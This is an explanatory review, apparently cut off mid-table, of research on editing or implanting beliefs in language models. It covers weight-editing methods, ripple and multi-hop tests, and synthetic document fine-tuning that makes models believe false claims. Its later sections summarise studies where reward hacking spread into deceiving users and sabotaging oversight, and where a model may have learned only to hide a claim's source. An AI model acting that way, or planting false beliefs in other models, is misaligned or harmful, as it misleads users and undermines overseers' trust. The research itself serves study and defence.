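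In one of these sets, MEMIT got Llama 3 to give the new answer 98.2% of the time for prompts like "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". When the prompt ended in "is not", the model still gave the new answer 69.4% of the time. The researchers also tried the reverse, editing in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English. When asked what it is, models edited this way gave the answer the edit had ruled out 81.5% of the time.

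Liu and colleagues think the edits create little more than a link between a name and a word. The calculation searches for the most efficient change that produces "English" after "Darrieux", and it doesn't require the model to take the words in between into account.

Language models can have trouble with "not" in other contexts too, so the negation test may partly reflect a more general weakness. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Liu and colleagues gave the edited models the full statement, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked whether it was true. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the matching statement correctly only 37.3% of the time. In many cases, then, it gave an answer that it would also reject as false, which means it had no stable belief on the matter. Hase and colleagues had seen the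 same thing in their tiny model, which had hardly learned any language, but poor language ability doesn't explain the result in Qwen2.5.

But the paper's claim that every method collapses on every set of facts is too strong. On one set, Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of the negated questions. Edits in that set also succeeded less often, between 65% and 78% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that pushing harder for the new answer makes the model less sensitive to meaning. If they are right, a gentler setting may do better on both counts, though fewer edits would succeed.

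### What later training does to an edit

An edit does not weaken with time alone, but owners regularly fine-tune their models for new tasks, and companies that download a model often fine-tune it further.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether edits survive fine-tuning in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They made as many as 10,000 edits and then trained the models on unrelated material, mostly questions that test common sense. In one case, they used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama 2, and 93.2% of them succeeded. The success rate fell to 50.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to the weights, and to 24.4% when they fine-tuned all the weights instead.

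Edits to GPT-J survived fine-tuning better. With the same number of AlphaEdit edits, its success rate went from 99.3% to 99.0% when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights. On average, fine-tuning removed about 16% of the success rate in GPT-J and about 40% in Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may have to do with the size of GPT-J's feed-forward grids, but they compared too few models to establish that.

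AlphaEdit's edits were generally easier to remove than MEMIT's, possibly because of how AlphaEdit protects old knowledge. It writes new facts in directions that the model doesn't use for existing facts. Later training can then overwrite those directions without raising the loss on the new task.

When fine-tuning removes an edit, the original belief doesn't always come back. One edit changed where the model placed the engraver Laurent Cars's work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Another changed the television programme *Savdhaan India*'s country from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered "India" again. These examples are hand-picked, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurs. They noticed that common words such as "English" tended to survive as answers, while rare ones tended to disappear.

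Another of their results suggests that fine-tuning erases edited facts more easily than the facts around them. The researchers used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama 2 from a different set of facts, then fine-tuned only the edited layers. The edits' success rate fell from 100% to 57.8%. The fine-tuning also repaired some of the damage the edits had done to neighbouring subjects, for which the model ranked the original answer above the edited one 79.5% of the time, up from 72.4%.

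Further training is a fairly easy way for an owner to weaken a false belief that they suspect someone has planted in a downloaded model. But the owner may also have to redo their own corrections after every round of training.

### The best reply from the editors

Researchers who develop editing methods have responded to some of these criticisms. The strongest results so far under realistic conditions come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EtCon*. They argue that an edit can put a fact into the weights without the model using it when it writes its own answers, so they train the model in two stages.

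The researchers first fine-tune a few feed-forward layers. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers replace its final answer with the new one. They then train the model on the edited text, limiting how much each step can change it. In the second stage, which they call consolidation, the model writes several complete answers to each question. A reward system scores the answers for accuracy, format, brevity and consistency, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

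After 1,000 successive edits with EtCon, Qwen2.5 answered 75.1% of the edited questions correctly and Llama 3 answered 70.7%, compared with 0% and 18.2% with AlphaEdit. The questions came from Yang and colleagues' collection, and another language model again judged the answers. On paraphrased questions, both models scored about 63% with EtCon. Qwen2.5's score on a general exam fell only slightly, from 79.5% to 78.5%. In a longer run on another set of facts, EtCon's success rate fell gradually, from 73.5% after 1,000 edits to 58.2% after 3,000.

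Most of the visible change comes after the second stage. In one set of facts, Llama 3 gave the new answer only 3.3% of the time after the first stage and 67.1% after both. But rewards achieve little without an edit. In another set, they raised an unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for consistency, the model often gave the new answer and then immediately went back to the old one. The old belief had survived the edit, and the model needed further training to stop expressing it.

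EtCon shows that an owner can correct hundreds of facts in a model's realistic answers without wrecking the model, a real improvement on the methods Yang and colleagues tested. But the process is less like the quick, precise repair originally intended and more like retraining the model on a list of questions. About a quarter of the corrections still fail, and more than a third fail when someone rewords the question. Even a model that answers questions well might fail the negation test or lose its edits during later fine-tuning.

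Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, reduced the damage to neighbouring facts. They noticed that part of every key is the same for many subjects, such as the part that marks a word as a name. An edit that uses this shared part will affect all of them, as Ana's edit affected Marta. SUIT removes the shared part before calculating the change. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, 99.7% of the edits worked and the model kept 74.2% of its answers about neighbouring subjects, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit. These figures are not comparable with EtCon's because Park and colleagues used short benchmark prompts.

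Even careful editing can do damage that the usual checks miss. In Anand's cleanest experiment, 1,000 edits made with a cautious form of LoRA did not change Qwen2.5's MMLU score. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted its memory of unedited facts, and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to the passage's. Before editing, this preference varied a great deal from fact to fact. Afterwards, the spread was 36% smaller. The model had become worse at judging when to trust its memory and when to trust a document. It had also become worse at telling which of its own answers were likely to be right, and a random change to the weights of the same size had almost no such effect. Correcting a model's beliefs this way therefore weakens the ability it needs to handle new evidence.

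### What an edit costs

ROME takes two seconds to edit a fact in GPT-2 XL on a single NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. At ordinary rental prices, that costs a small fraction of a cent. The method also needs the Wikipedia statistics, which have to be computed once for each model. MEND and similar methods train a second network to predict the right change. That training takes hours to days, but each edit then takes only about a tenth of a second. EtCon takes more computation per fact than a single calculation, because the model has to write several full answers to each edited question and learn from them.

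Computing the edit is the smallest part of the owner's work. Someone also has to find the mistake, check the new answer in several wordings, look for damage elsewhere in the model, and repeat all this after the next round of fine-tuning. If changing one fact affects others, each of those may need its own edit.

All these figures come from small models, most of them several years old. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and even papers from 2026 mostly use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *HiEdit* (2026), for example, tests its method on Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Cheng and colleagues also tried a DeepSeek model but left it out because the editing methods worked so poorly on it. The success rates and failures may not be the same in the much larger models that most people now use. Those models often reason at length before they answer, which may help them notice what follows from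 a new fact but also gives an old belief more chances to come back.

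## Whether the consequences of a changed belief follow

If an owner edits a model so that Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. In Hase and colleagues' tiny model, answers that depended on an edited fact almost never changed. Larger models, which store a lot of information about the real world, might do better.

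### Six tests of a single edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) turned 4,000 Wikidata facts into edits and generated test questions about what should follow from each one. Some edits have far more consequences than others. An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France would also change the Colosseum's country and the city's language, whereas one that gives someone another sibling affects only a few other facts.

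In one of their examples, the edit falsely makes a man called Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince. The table shows the six tests applied to this edit. The scores come from Park and colleagues, who tried three editing methods on 100 edits of well-known subjects.

| Test | What should be true after the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 21% | 26% | 19% |
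| Composition, edited fact needed first | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Composition, edited fact needed second | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aliases | Prince has the same new sibling under his full name | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100% | 100% | 7% |
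| Specificity | Prince still has the same mother | 60% | 50% | 22% |

AlphaEdit always carried the new fact over to the subject's other names, but it produced its logical consequences only about a fifth of the time. It also changed 40% of the facts about the subject that were unrelated to the edit.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 63% of the facts that should have changed did so, and the model lost 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Edits therefore disturbed facts they should have left alone about as often as they updated dependent ones, as one would expect if edits spread to subjects with similar keys regardless of their logical connections.

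A model that gets a consequence of an edit wrong may no longer hold the old belief. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model edited with ROME. The model gave the original answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, for example by writing "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong name or unrelated text.

Edits to facts about famous subjects were especially unlikely to produce the logical consequences. With ROME on GPT-J, the score for logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues think this may be because a model stores more facts connected to a famous subject, so more of them have to change. Larger models did better overall, at least up to 20 billion parameters, the size of the largest model edited.

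Some of these scores may understate how well the models draw consequences. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, point out that the tests take the linking facts from Wikidata, which may not match what the model believes. Suppose an edit changes which university a woman attended, and the test then asks which city she lived in. A model that is wrong about where the university is will fail even if it draws the right conclusion from what it believes.

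### Questions that take several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested chains of up to four facts. In one example, they made two false edits, that James Watt created the film *WALL-E* and that the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing. They then asked which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is based in. The original answer is Emeryville, California, because Andrew Stanton created the film and his employer, Pixar, is based there. After the edits, the answer should be Beijing, which follows from the two edits and a fact the model already knew, that Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow.

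After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the new facts when asked about them directly, but it answered only 7.0% of the multi-step questions correctly. Before editing, it had given the original answers to 40.5% of them. The marking was lenient, since a correct answer to any of three phrasings of a question counted. ROME inserted all of the edits that reflected real changes in the world, but the edited model answered only 0.3% of the questions that depended on them, down from 34.3%.

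The fall from 40.5% to 7.0% probably overstates how much harm editing does. Zhong and colleagues used only questions for which GPT-J could recall each separate fact, and even the unedited model failed to combine them more than half the time. Its training text may also have contained some of the combined answers. For example, a newspaper article might well name the prime minister's wife, but no article connects *WALL-E* with Beijing. The edited model therefore had to do more of the reasoning that GPT-J already did poorly. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which reviews this research, accuracy after editing generally falls further with each extra reasoning step.

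### Why an edit can come too late

One explanation for these failures is the order in which a model uses its layers. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" without writing out its reasoning, a model must identify the building as the Burj Khalifa and then retrieve the country it is in. Both steps happen in a single pass through the layers, so the second must use later layers than the first.

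Suppose an owner edits layer 5 of a model so that it places the Burj Khalifa in Spain. If the model identifies the building only at layer 10, the calculation has already passed the layer that holds the new fact, and a later layer may supply the old answer, the United Arab Emirates. Eden Biran and colleagues called this problem "hopping too late" in a 2024 paper of that name.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* by using ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers. When the model needed the edited fact for the second step of a question, it answered 3.9% of the questions correctly after an edit to layer 5 and 10.0% after an edit to layer 20. The pattern reversed when the model needed the edited fact for the first step, for example after an edit that made the Eiffel Tower the tallest building. It then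 answered 28.3% correctly after an edit to layer 5 and 3.3% after an edit to layer 20.

This fits the theory, though late edits also depend more on the exact wording of the question, which partly hides the effect. When the researchers reworded a direct question about the edited fact, the model gave the new answer 92.5% of the time after an edit to layer 5 and only 31.7% after an edit to layer 20.

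The theory may also help explain the two composition scores in the table above, but the depth of the edit is unlikely to be the only cause. Park and colleagues edited only early layers, and AlphaEdit scored 48% when the model had to use the edited fact first and 0% when it had to use it second. But all three methods scored exactly zero in the second case, which is odd, and in Cohen and colleagues' tests of GPT-2, ROME scored about 38% on both kinds of composition.

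If an edit can be in the wrong layer, an obvious fix is to make it in several, which He and colleagues call redundant editing. When they wrote each new fact into six layers between 5 and 20, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. Accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8% on questions that needed the edited fact in the second step, but fell from 28.3% to 23.3% on the others.

The side effects were so severe that few owners would accept them for correct answers to less than a third of the questions. The share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the right answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its writing became repetitive. The model also favoured the edited answer so strongly that it gave it in place of others. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest building may answer "Eiffel Tower" when asked which country the tallest building is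 in. Before editing, the model failed 3% of the questions that it would have got right if it couldn't give the intermediate answer. This share rose to 30% after a single edit to layer 5, and to 56% after the same edit to six layers.

### Editing the consequences as well

Another approach is to work out what follows from an edit and write that into the model too. Dong and colleagues noticed that a model edited to name a new American president would still name the previous president's wife as first lady. They searched Wikidata for rules connecting such facts, for example that the first lady is the president's spouse, and kept those that the model classified as generally true. For each edit, their program finds the rules that apply, queries the model for the missing fact (here, the new president's spouse), and writes both the new fact and the conclusion into the model.

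Including the additional facts in the edits raised MEMIT's logical generalisation on Llama 3 from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT performs poorly when several edits concern the same subject. With ordinary fine-tuning, logical generalisation rose from 19.2% to 65.5% and all the original edits remained intact.

A rule doesn't always determine what should change. If an edit makes Alice and Carol sisters, they should have the same father, but the rule doesn't determine whether he is Alice's father or Carol's. Carol's father might have adopted Alice, or Alice's father might have adopted Carol. The same difficulty arises with Obama and Trudeau, and Dong and colleagues deal with it by listing both possibilities and letting the user choose.

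Huang and colleagues go further and plan all the changes together. For each edit, their method lists some related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. It then searches for a new value v for every fact that should change, by minimising the sum of three costs:

cost = Σ −log P(new answer given vᵢ) + 1.2 × Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + 0.9 × Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when the new values produce the right answers. The second penalises large changes from Wkᵢ, the value the model currently stores for fact i. This penalty is larger when dᵢ is high, which happens if the key of fact i resembles the key of something that should stay the same. In the small memory of city managers, the second sum would limit Ana's edit because Marta's key is so close to hers. The third sum penalises very different values for facts with similar keys, since a single grid of weights can't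 easily produce them. If the planned values still don't give the right answers, the method doesn't make the edit.

Across 839 edits of popular subjects on Llama 3, the method scored 72.1% for logical generalisation (the best competitor scored 63.1%), 58.2% for composition (49.3%) and 72.4% for specificity (58.7%). The 3.7% of edits that it refused count against it in these scores. The competing methods also received the lists of related facts, so these results are not comparable with Park and colleagues' scores.

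These are real improvements, but the program still writes the consequences into the model one by one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list can't guarantee the right answer about facts not on it, and that a stronger test would leave some of the consequences off the list. Until someone runs that test, it is unclear to what extent the model has learned to draw conclusions from an edit, and not just more answers.

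### Telling the model instead

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", without changing the weights. They asked the same test questions, and this method did best overall. It beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and on GPT-3 it averaged 77.7% across the six tests for popular subjects. GPT-3 got 86.1% of the composition questions right when the edited fact came first and 65.6% when it came second.

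The layer account suggests a reason. An edit is stored in particular layers, so the model can use it only if it needs the fact when its computation reaches those layers. When the new fact is in the context window, attention in any layer can bring it in, so it is available for both steps.

Written reasoning helps in a similar way. Once a model has written "The tallest building is the Burj Khalifa", it starts again from the first layer to produce the next word, and the building's name is now part of the text. An edit in an early layer can then take effect even if it didn't before. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, GPT-J edited with ROME answered 7.4% of multi-step questions correctly, and 19.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. That is still only half the unedited model's score, so reasoning doesn't fully make up for a poor edit.

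Zhong and colleagues got much better results by combining reasoning with new facts supplied as text. Their system, MeLLo, keeps the facts in a searchable list and answers a question in stages:

1. The model writes down the first smaller question that it needs to answer.
2. It gives a provisional answer from its own memory.
3. A search program finds the most relevant fact on the list.
4. The model checks whether this fact contradicts its answer, and corrects the answer if so.
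5. It repeats the process with the next smaller question until it can answer the original one.

With MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the questions about invented changes, compared with 11.8% when it reasoned in writing after being edited with MEMIT. GPT-3.5 with MeLLo correctly answered 52.1% of the questions about invented changes and 91.1% of those about real changes. MeLLo has to find the right facts in its list, which gets harder as the list grows. When the list held the edits for 3,000 questions, GPT-3.5's score on invented changes fell to 30.9%. These models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models reason far better, as Filbry and colleagues' results suggest, so they would probably follow chains of facts better too.

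Logical generalisation remained difficult even with the fact in the prompt. GPT-3 scored only 31.0% on it for popular subjects, often because it declined to answer. Declining may be partly reasonable, since someone asked to imagine that Prince had another brother could fairly say that she doesn't know who the brother's father would be. Using the prompt also means that the owner has to supply the fact again in every new conversation.

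### How beliefs move together in people

People's beliefs also depend on one another, but researchers usually study this with opinions instead of chains of facts. In *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, Dalege and van der Does (2022) asked Americans about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines. They treated a person's views on each subject as a network of 20 beliefs. Some were moral, such as whether vaccines benefit children, and others were about what doctors, relatives or scientists think.

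In their model, each belief b has a value between −1 (complete disagreement) and 1 (complete agreement). A tie ω between two beliefs shows how strongly they go together across the whole sample, after allowing for all the others. The dissonance H of a belief is its total disagreement with the beliefs it is tied to:

Hᵢ = Σ ωᵢⱼ |bᵢ − bⱼ|

Suppose someone trusts scientists (0.8) but doubts that vaccines work (−0.5), and the tie between the two beliefs is 0.3. The dissonance between them is 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39. She can reduce this to 0.09 either by coming to believe that vaccines work (0.5) or by losing her trust in scientists (−0.2). So the model predicts that people with conflicting beliefs will change their minds more, but not in which direction.

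It also predicts that they will do so mainly when they are paying attention to the conflict. The chance that a belief moves to a new value is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × ΔH))

where ΔH is the change in dissonance and β measures how closely the beliefs hang together at the time, which the researchers take as a sign of attention. If β is 0, the chance is 50% whatever happens to the dissonance. If β is 4, which is within the range they measured, a change that lowers dissonance by 0.30 has a 77% chance.

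To test this, the researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample three times over about a month, and 979 people completed all three surveys. In the second survey, everyone answered the questions twice. In between, most participants read a message from the National Academies of Sciences about the safety of the food or the vaccines, while control groups read nothing. The researchers presented the message in several ways, for example by emphasising scientists or farmers.

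People with more dissonance changed their beliefs more, but the effect was modest. The correlation was 0.24 within the second survey and 0.13 over the roughly ten days before the third. A correlation of 0.24 means that dissonance accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much people changed. Dissonance also fell during the second survey, when people had just been thinking about the subject, but not afterwards.

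The message itself had little effect. Participants became more accepting of the scientific view on average, but so did the control groups, and for vaccines there was no significant difference between those who read a message and those who didn't. Overall, 62% of people moved towards the scientific view and 38% moved away from it. Only 15 people changed none of their answers.

Dissonance predicted change in people's overall views just as well in the control groups, so it seems to reflect a general tendency instead of a response to new evidence. The pattern may also come from careless answers. Someone who answers a few questions carelessly will appear to hold conflicting beliefs, and will probably give more typical answers the next time, which would look like a reduction in dissonance even if she had not changed her mind. Unlike the editing experiments, the study also didn't change one chosen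 belief and then follow its effects on the others.

A direct comparison of scores would therefore be misleading. If the prime minister changes, the right answer about the prime minister's spouse follows from who the new prime minister is and whom that person is married to. Nothing so definite follows from learning that vaccines are safe. A person who responds by trusting scientists less has still made her beliefs more consistent, whereas a model that names the wrong spouse has made a mistake. Nobody in Dalege and van der Does's study had to answer a question like the one about the spouse, so the study can't show whether people would do better than an edited model.

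Telling a model something in its prompt resembles telling a person more closely than editing its weights does. A person who hears that the prime minister has changed can use the words to work out what else must be different. A model can do the same with news in its prompt, and it handles consequences best this way. An edit to the weights does not give the model a statement to reason from. For making consequences follow, the owner's access to the weights has so far been less useful than telling the model something in its prompt, which any user can do.

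## Experiments that train a model on new documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on generated documents that treat a new claim as true. The goal is for the claim to last as an edit would, and for the model to reason from it as it would from a prompt. A model gets its original beliefs by learning to predict documents whose writers took them for granted, so training on enough new documents might replace one of those beliefs. SDF has produced the strongest evidence so far that a model's owner can change what it believes.

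### Describing a world and training on it

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used SDF to teach Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world where the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
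2. A second language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It thinks of ideas for each kind, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short marker at the top of each document and mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They fine-tune the model with LoRA to predict all this text, as in pretraining, but leave the marker out of the loss.

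The documents average about 500 tokens, so each claim takes 20 million tokens of new text. Excluding training, writing them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 nano. That is thousands of times the cost of a ROME edit, but still very little for a company whose model has millions of users. Plausible claims needed fewer documents, with belief usually appearing between 2,000 and 10,000, which cost $4 to $20 to write with Haiku.

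Slocum and colleagues also found that documents worked best when they stated the claim directly and never contradicted the imagined world. Variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions, where 40,000 paraphrases of one description did about as well as 40,000 different documents. But variety greatly improved the model's use of the claim in other tasks.

### How deep the new beliefs went

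The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, from four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Example | What the claim conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
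| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The researchers compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, they used the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts written by Claude. AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it changes links between a subject and an object, so the researchers had to break each story into single sentences to use it. Giving it more rewordings of each sentence did not help.

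The first tests measured belief depth by whether the model used a claim without being asked about it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. With either SDF or prompting, the model used most claims in such answers, though egregious claims appeared least often. AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce this effect. The claim about gravity even affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. All the documents were in English, but the model's answers fitted the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

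When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false claim, while SDF models usually kept it unless it was egregious. In one test, the researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Some SDF models tried to persuade Claude instead, citing details from the imagined world. Reasoning for longer made little difference to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may not have been trained to question their own firm beliefs.

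SDF therefore does well on consequences and resistance to challenge, the two measures on which edits did worst. The scores may be somewhat too high, since another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

They also used probes to examine the models' internal activations. A probe trained on general knowledge classed most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for models that had only been given the claims in a prompt, and those models dropped the claims when challenged, so this result is weak evidence of a stable belief.

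A stricter test used a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and included 20 facts they had not implanted for comparison. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. The model seemed to represent the missed claims just like real knowledge.

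### Why gravity is harder than golf

After synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. It had learned to use the claim in some situations without acquiring a stable belief.

Quine's web of belief may explain why. Few other beliefs depend on where a golfer played in 2022, but the law of gravity is involved in everything the model has learned about orbits, tides and planets, and training on 40,000 documents leaves most of that unchanged. SDF also worked better when the false claim was more plausible. The probability that the original model gave to the false claim, relative to the true one, accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked. A model needs more evidence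 to accept a claim it initially gave a low probability, just as Rui needed strong evidence to stop thinking that Ana lived in Lisbon.

In other ways the models updated very badly. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This weakened belief in egregious claims but hardly affected belief in other claims, even when the warning listed exactly which parts were false. The model could recognise the problem when shown a document and asked, but it learned from the documents anyway. Replacing the invented experts in the documents with famous ones made no difference. People also keep using information they know has been retracted, but a reader would surely give some weight to 40,000 warnings like these.

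The researchers did prevent the new beliefs with one change, which was to train the model on conversations that included an instruction to *pretend* the claim was true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered normally. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Sturgeon and colleagues' results with historical characters fit this explanation, since ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to play the characters without changing its beliefs much.

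When a claim is implausible, the strict probes may be detecting the model's disbelief, or they may be picking up a difference in style, since the synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do.

### Do confident beliefs move most?

A small probing experiment appears to contradict the finding about plausibility. It used SDF to implant one of three egregious claims in each model, using versions of Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then measured the probability each model assigned to related statements. One claim was that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and a related statement was that schools had since updated their science curricula. Probabilities that began near 0 or 1 changed more than those that began near 0.5.

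Some of this is probably regression toward the mean, because probe readings are noisy. If a statement's usual reading is 0.2 but it scores 0.05 by chance before training, the next reading will probably be higher even if the model has learned nothing. One of the analyses also measured change in log-odds, which magnifies small differences near 0 and 1. On that scale, a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 is about as large as one from 0.5 to 0.75.

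Regression to the mean may not explain everything, because unrelated statements showed no such pattern. But there were only 20 statements of each kind per claim, and the related ones were chosen because they should move in a known direction, so those that started at the opposite end had the most room to move. Training the model on neutral text and measuring the same related statements again would be a better check. Even a real effect would not mean that confident beliefs are easy to overturn, because a statement can move a long way, from 0.02 to 0.2, and the model will still treat it as false.

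### One model for any false claim

Ordinary SDF needs new documents and a new training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make one training run work for any claim. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on documents about many different false claims, and put each document's claim in a special tag before the text. They wanted the model to act as if it had already learned whatever an owner later wrote in the tag.

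The belief rate is the share of answers that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. For claims the model had never seen in training, the rate on simple questions was 0.09 before any training, 0.65 after training on 100 other claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The rate started low partly because the original model often said the claim came from the prompt. In a smaller test, the original model went along with the tagged claim in 30% of all answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of all answers.

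Prompt-conditioned SDF worked almost as well as ordinary SDF when the model had to work out a claim's implications or make an estimate that depended on it. It was weaker when the user asked whether the model was sure and then insisted that authoritative sources contradicted it. It also did poorly on claims about events after the knowledge cutoff, because the model had no information about them and tended to credit the prompt.

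Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief by translating the model's internal activations into words and counting terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms were common when the original model processed a false claim in the tag. In the trained model, they were about as rare as with true claims. The researchers then rewarded the model for using the claim without naming its source. This raised the belief rate, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

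The method combines two of the three ways to give a model a belief. The owner changes the weights once and can then add each new belief with one line of text. But the belief lasts only while that line is in the context window, and so far it has been easier to overturn than a belief the owner has trained in separately.

### When belief doesn't reach behaviour

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitudes they expressed when asked directly about these subjects. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims affected a model's work, but in this study the models' answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour in other tasks did not change. Fine-tuning on conversations that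 expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect the models' results on another task, a test of gender bias.

The two results may be compatible. A model writing code for an oven has to choose some temperature, and a belief that cakes bake at 450°F supplies one. Learning that factory farming causes suffering doesn't determine what a model should do in a task about something else, because that also depends on its goals. Still, documents can change a model's behavior in some cases. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which only discussed a model's tendency to cheat could make it cheat more or less often.

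A model can also pass the usual tests for an implanted belief without that belief guiding what it learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by making its program quit before the tests run. Models that learn to cheat in training often start behaving badly elsewhere, by deceiving users or sabotaging oversight. Saying in the training prompt that such cheating is acceptable can prevent this spread.

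The researchers tried to achieve the same by teaching a model a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. But when it learned to cheat on coding problems, its bad behaviour spread further than in models not trained on the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined scale of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

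SDF did steer later learning when the researchers used it to link reward hacking to particular ethical views, a connection the model had not made before. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF is better at adding a new association than at overriding an old one. This helps explain why the method is useful to developers despite such failures. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents about a model's intended values affected what it learned from later examples of good conduct. Anthropic includes documents of this sort in the training of its model, Claude.

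### False capitals and a guessing game

SDF documents describe a coherent world, whereas much of the false text on the internet just repeats a false statement. A model may learn such a statement without anyone intending to change its beliefs. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studies what a model does with the statement after learning it.

Researchers trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models saw the same text with the right capitals. The researchers then tested how the models would use this information in a guessing game that never appeared in training. Each game has eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven questions about whether the capital is among four of the cities, and a simple program picks the card that best fits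 the answers.

In the illustration below, Rome is one of the six other cards.

| Answers that fit | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rome | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| A model torn between Paris and Berlin | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

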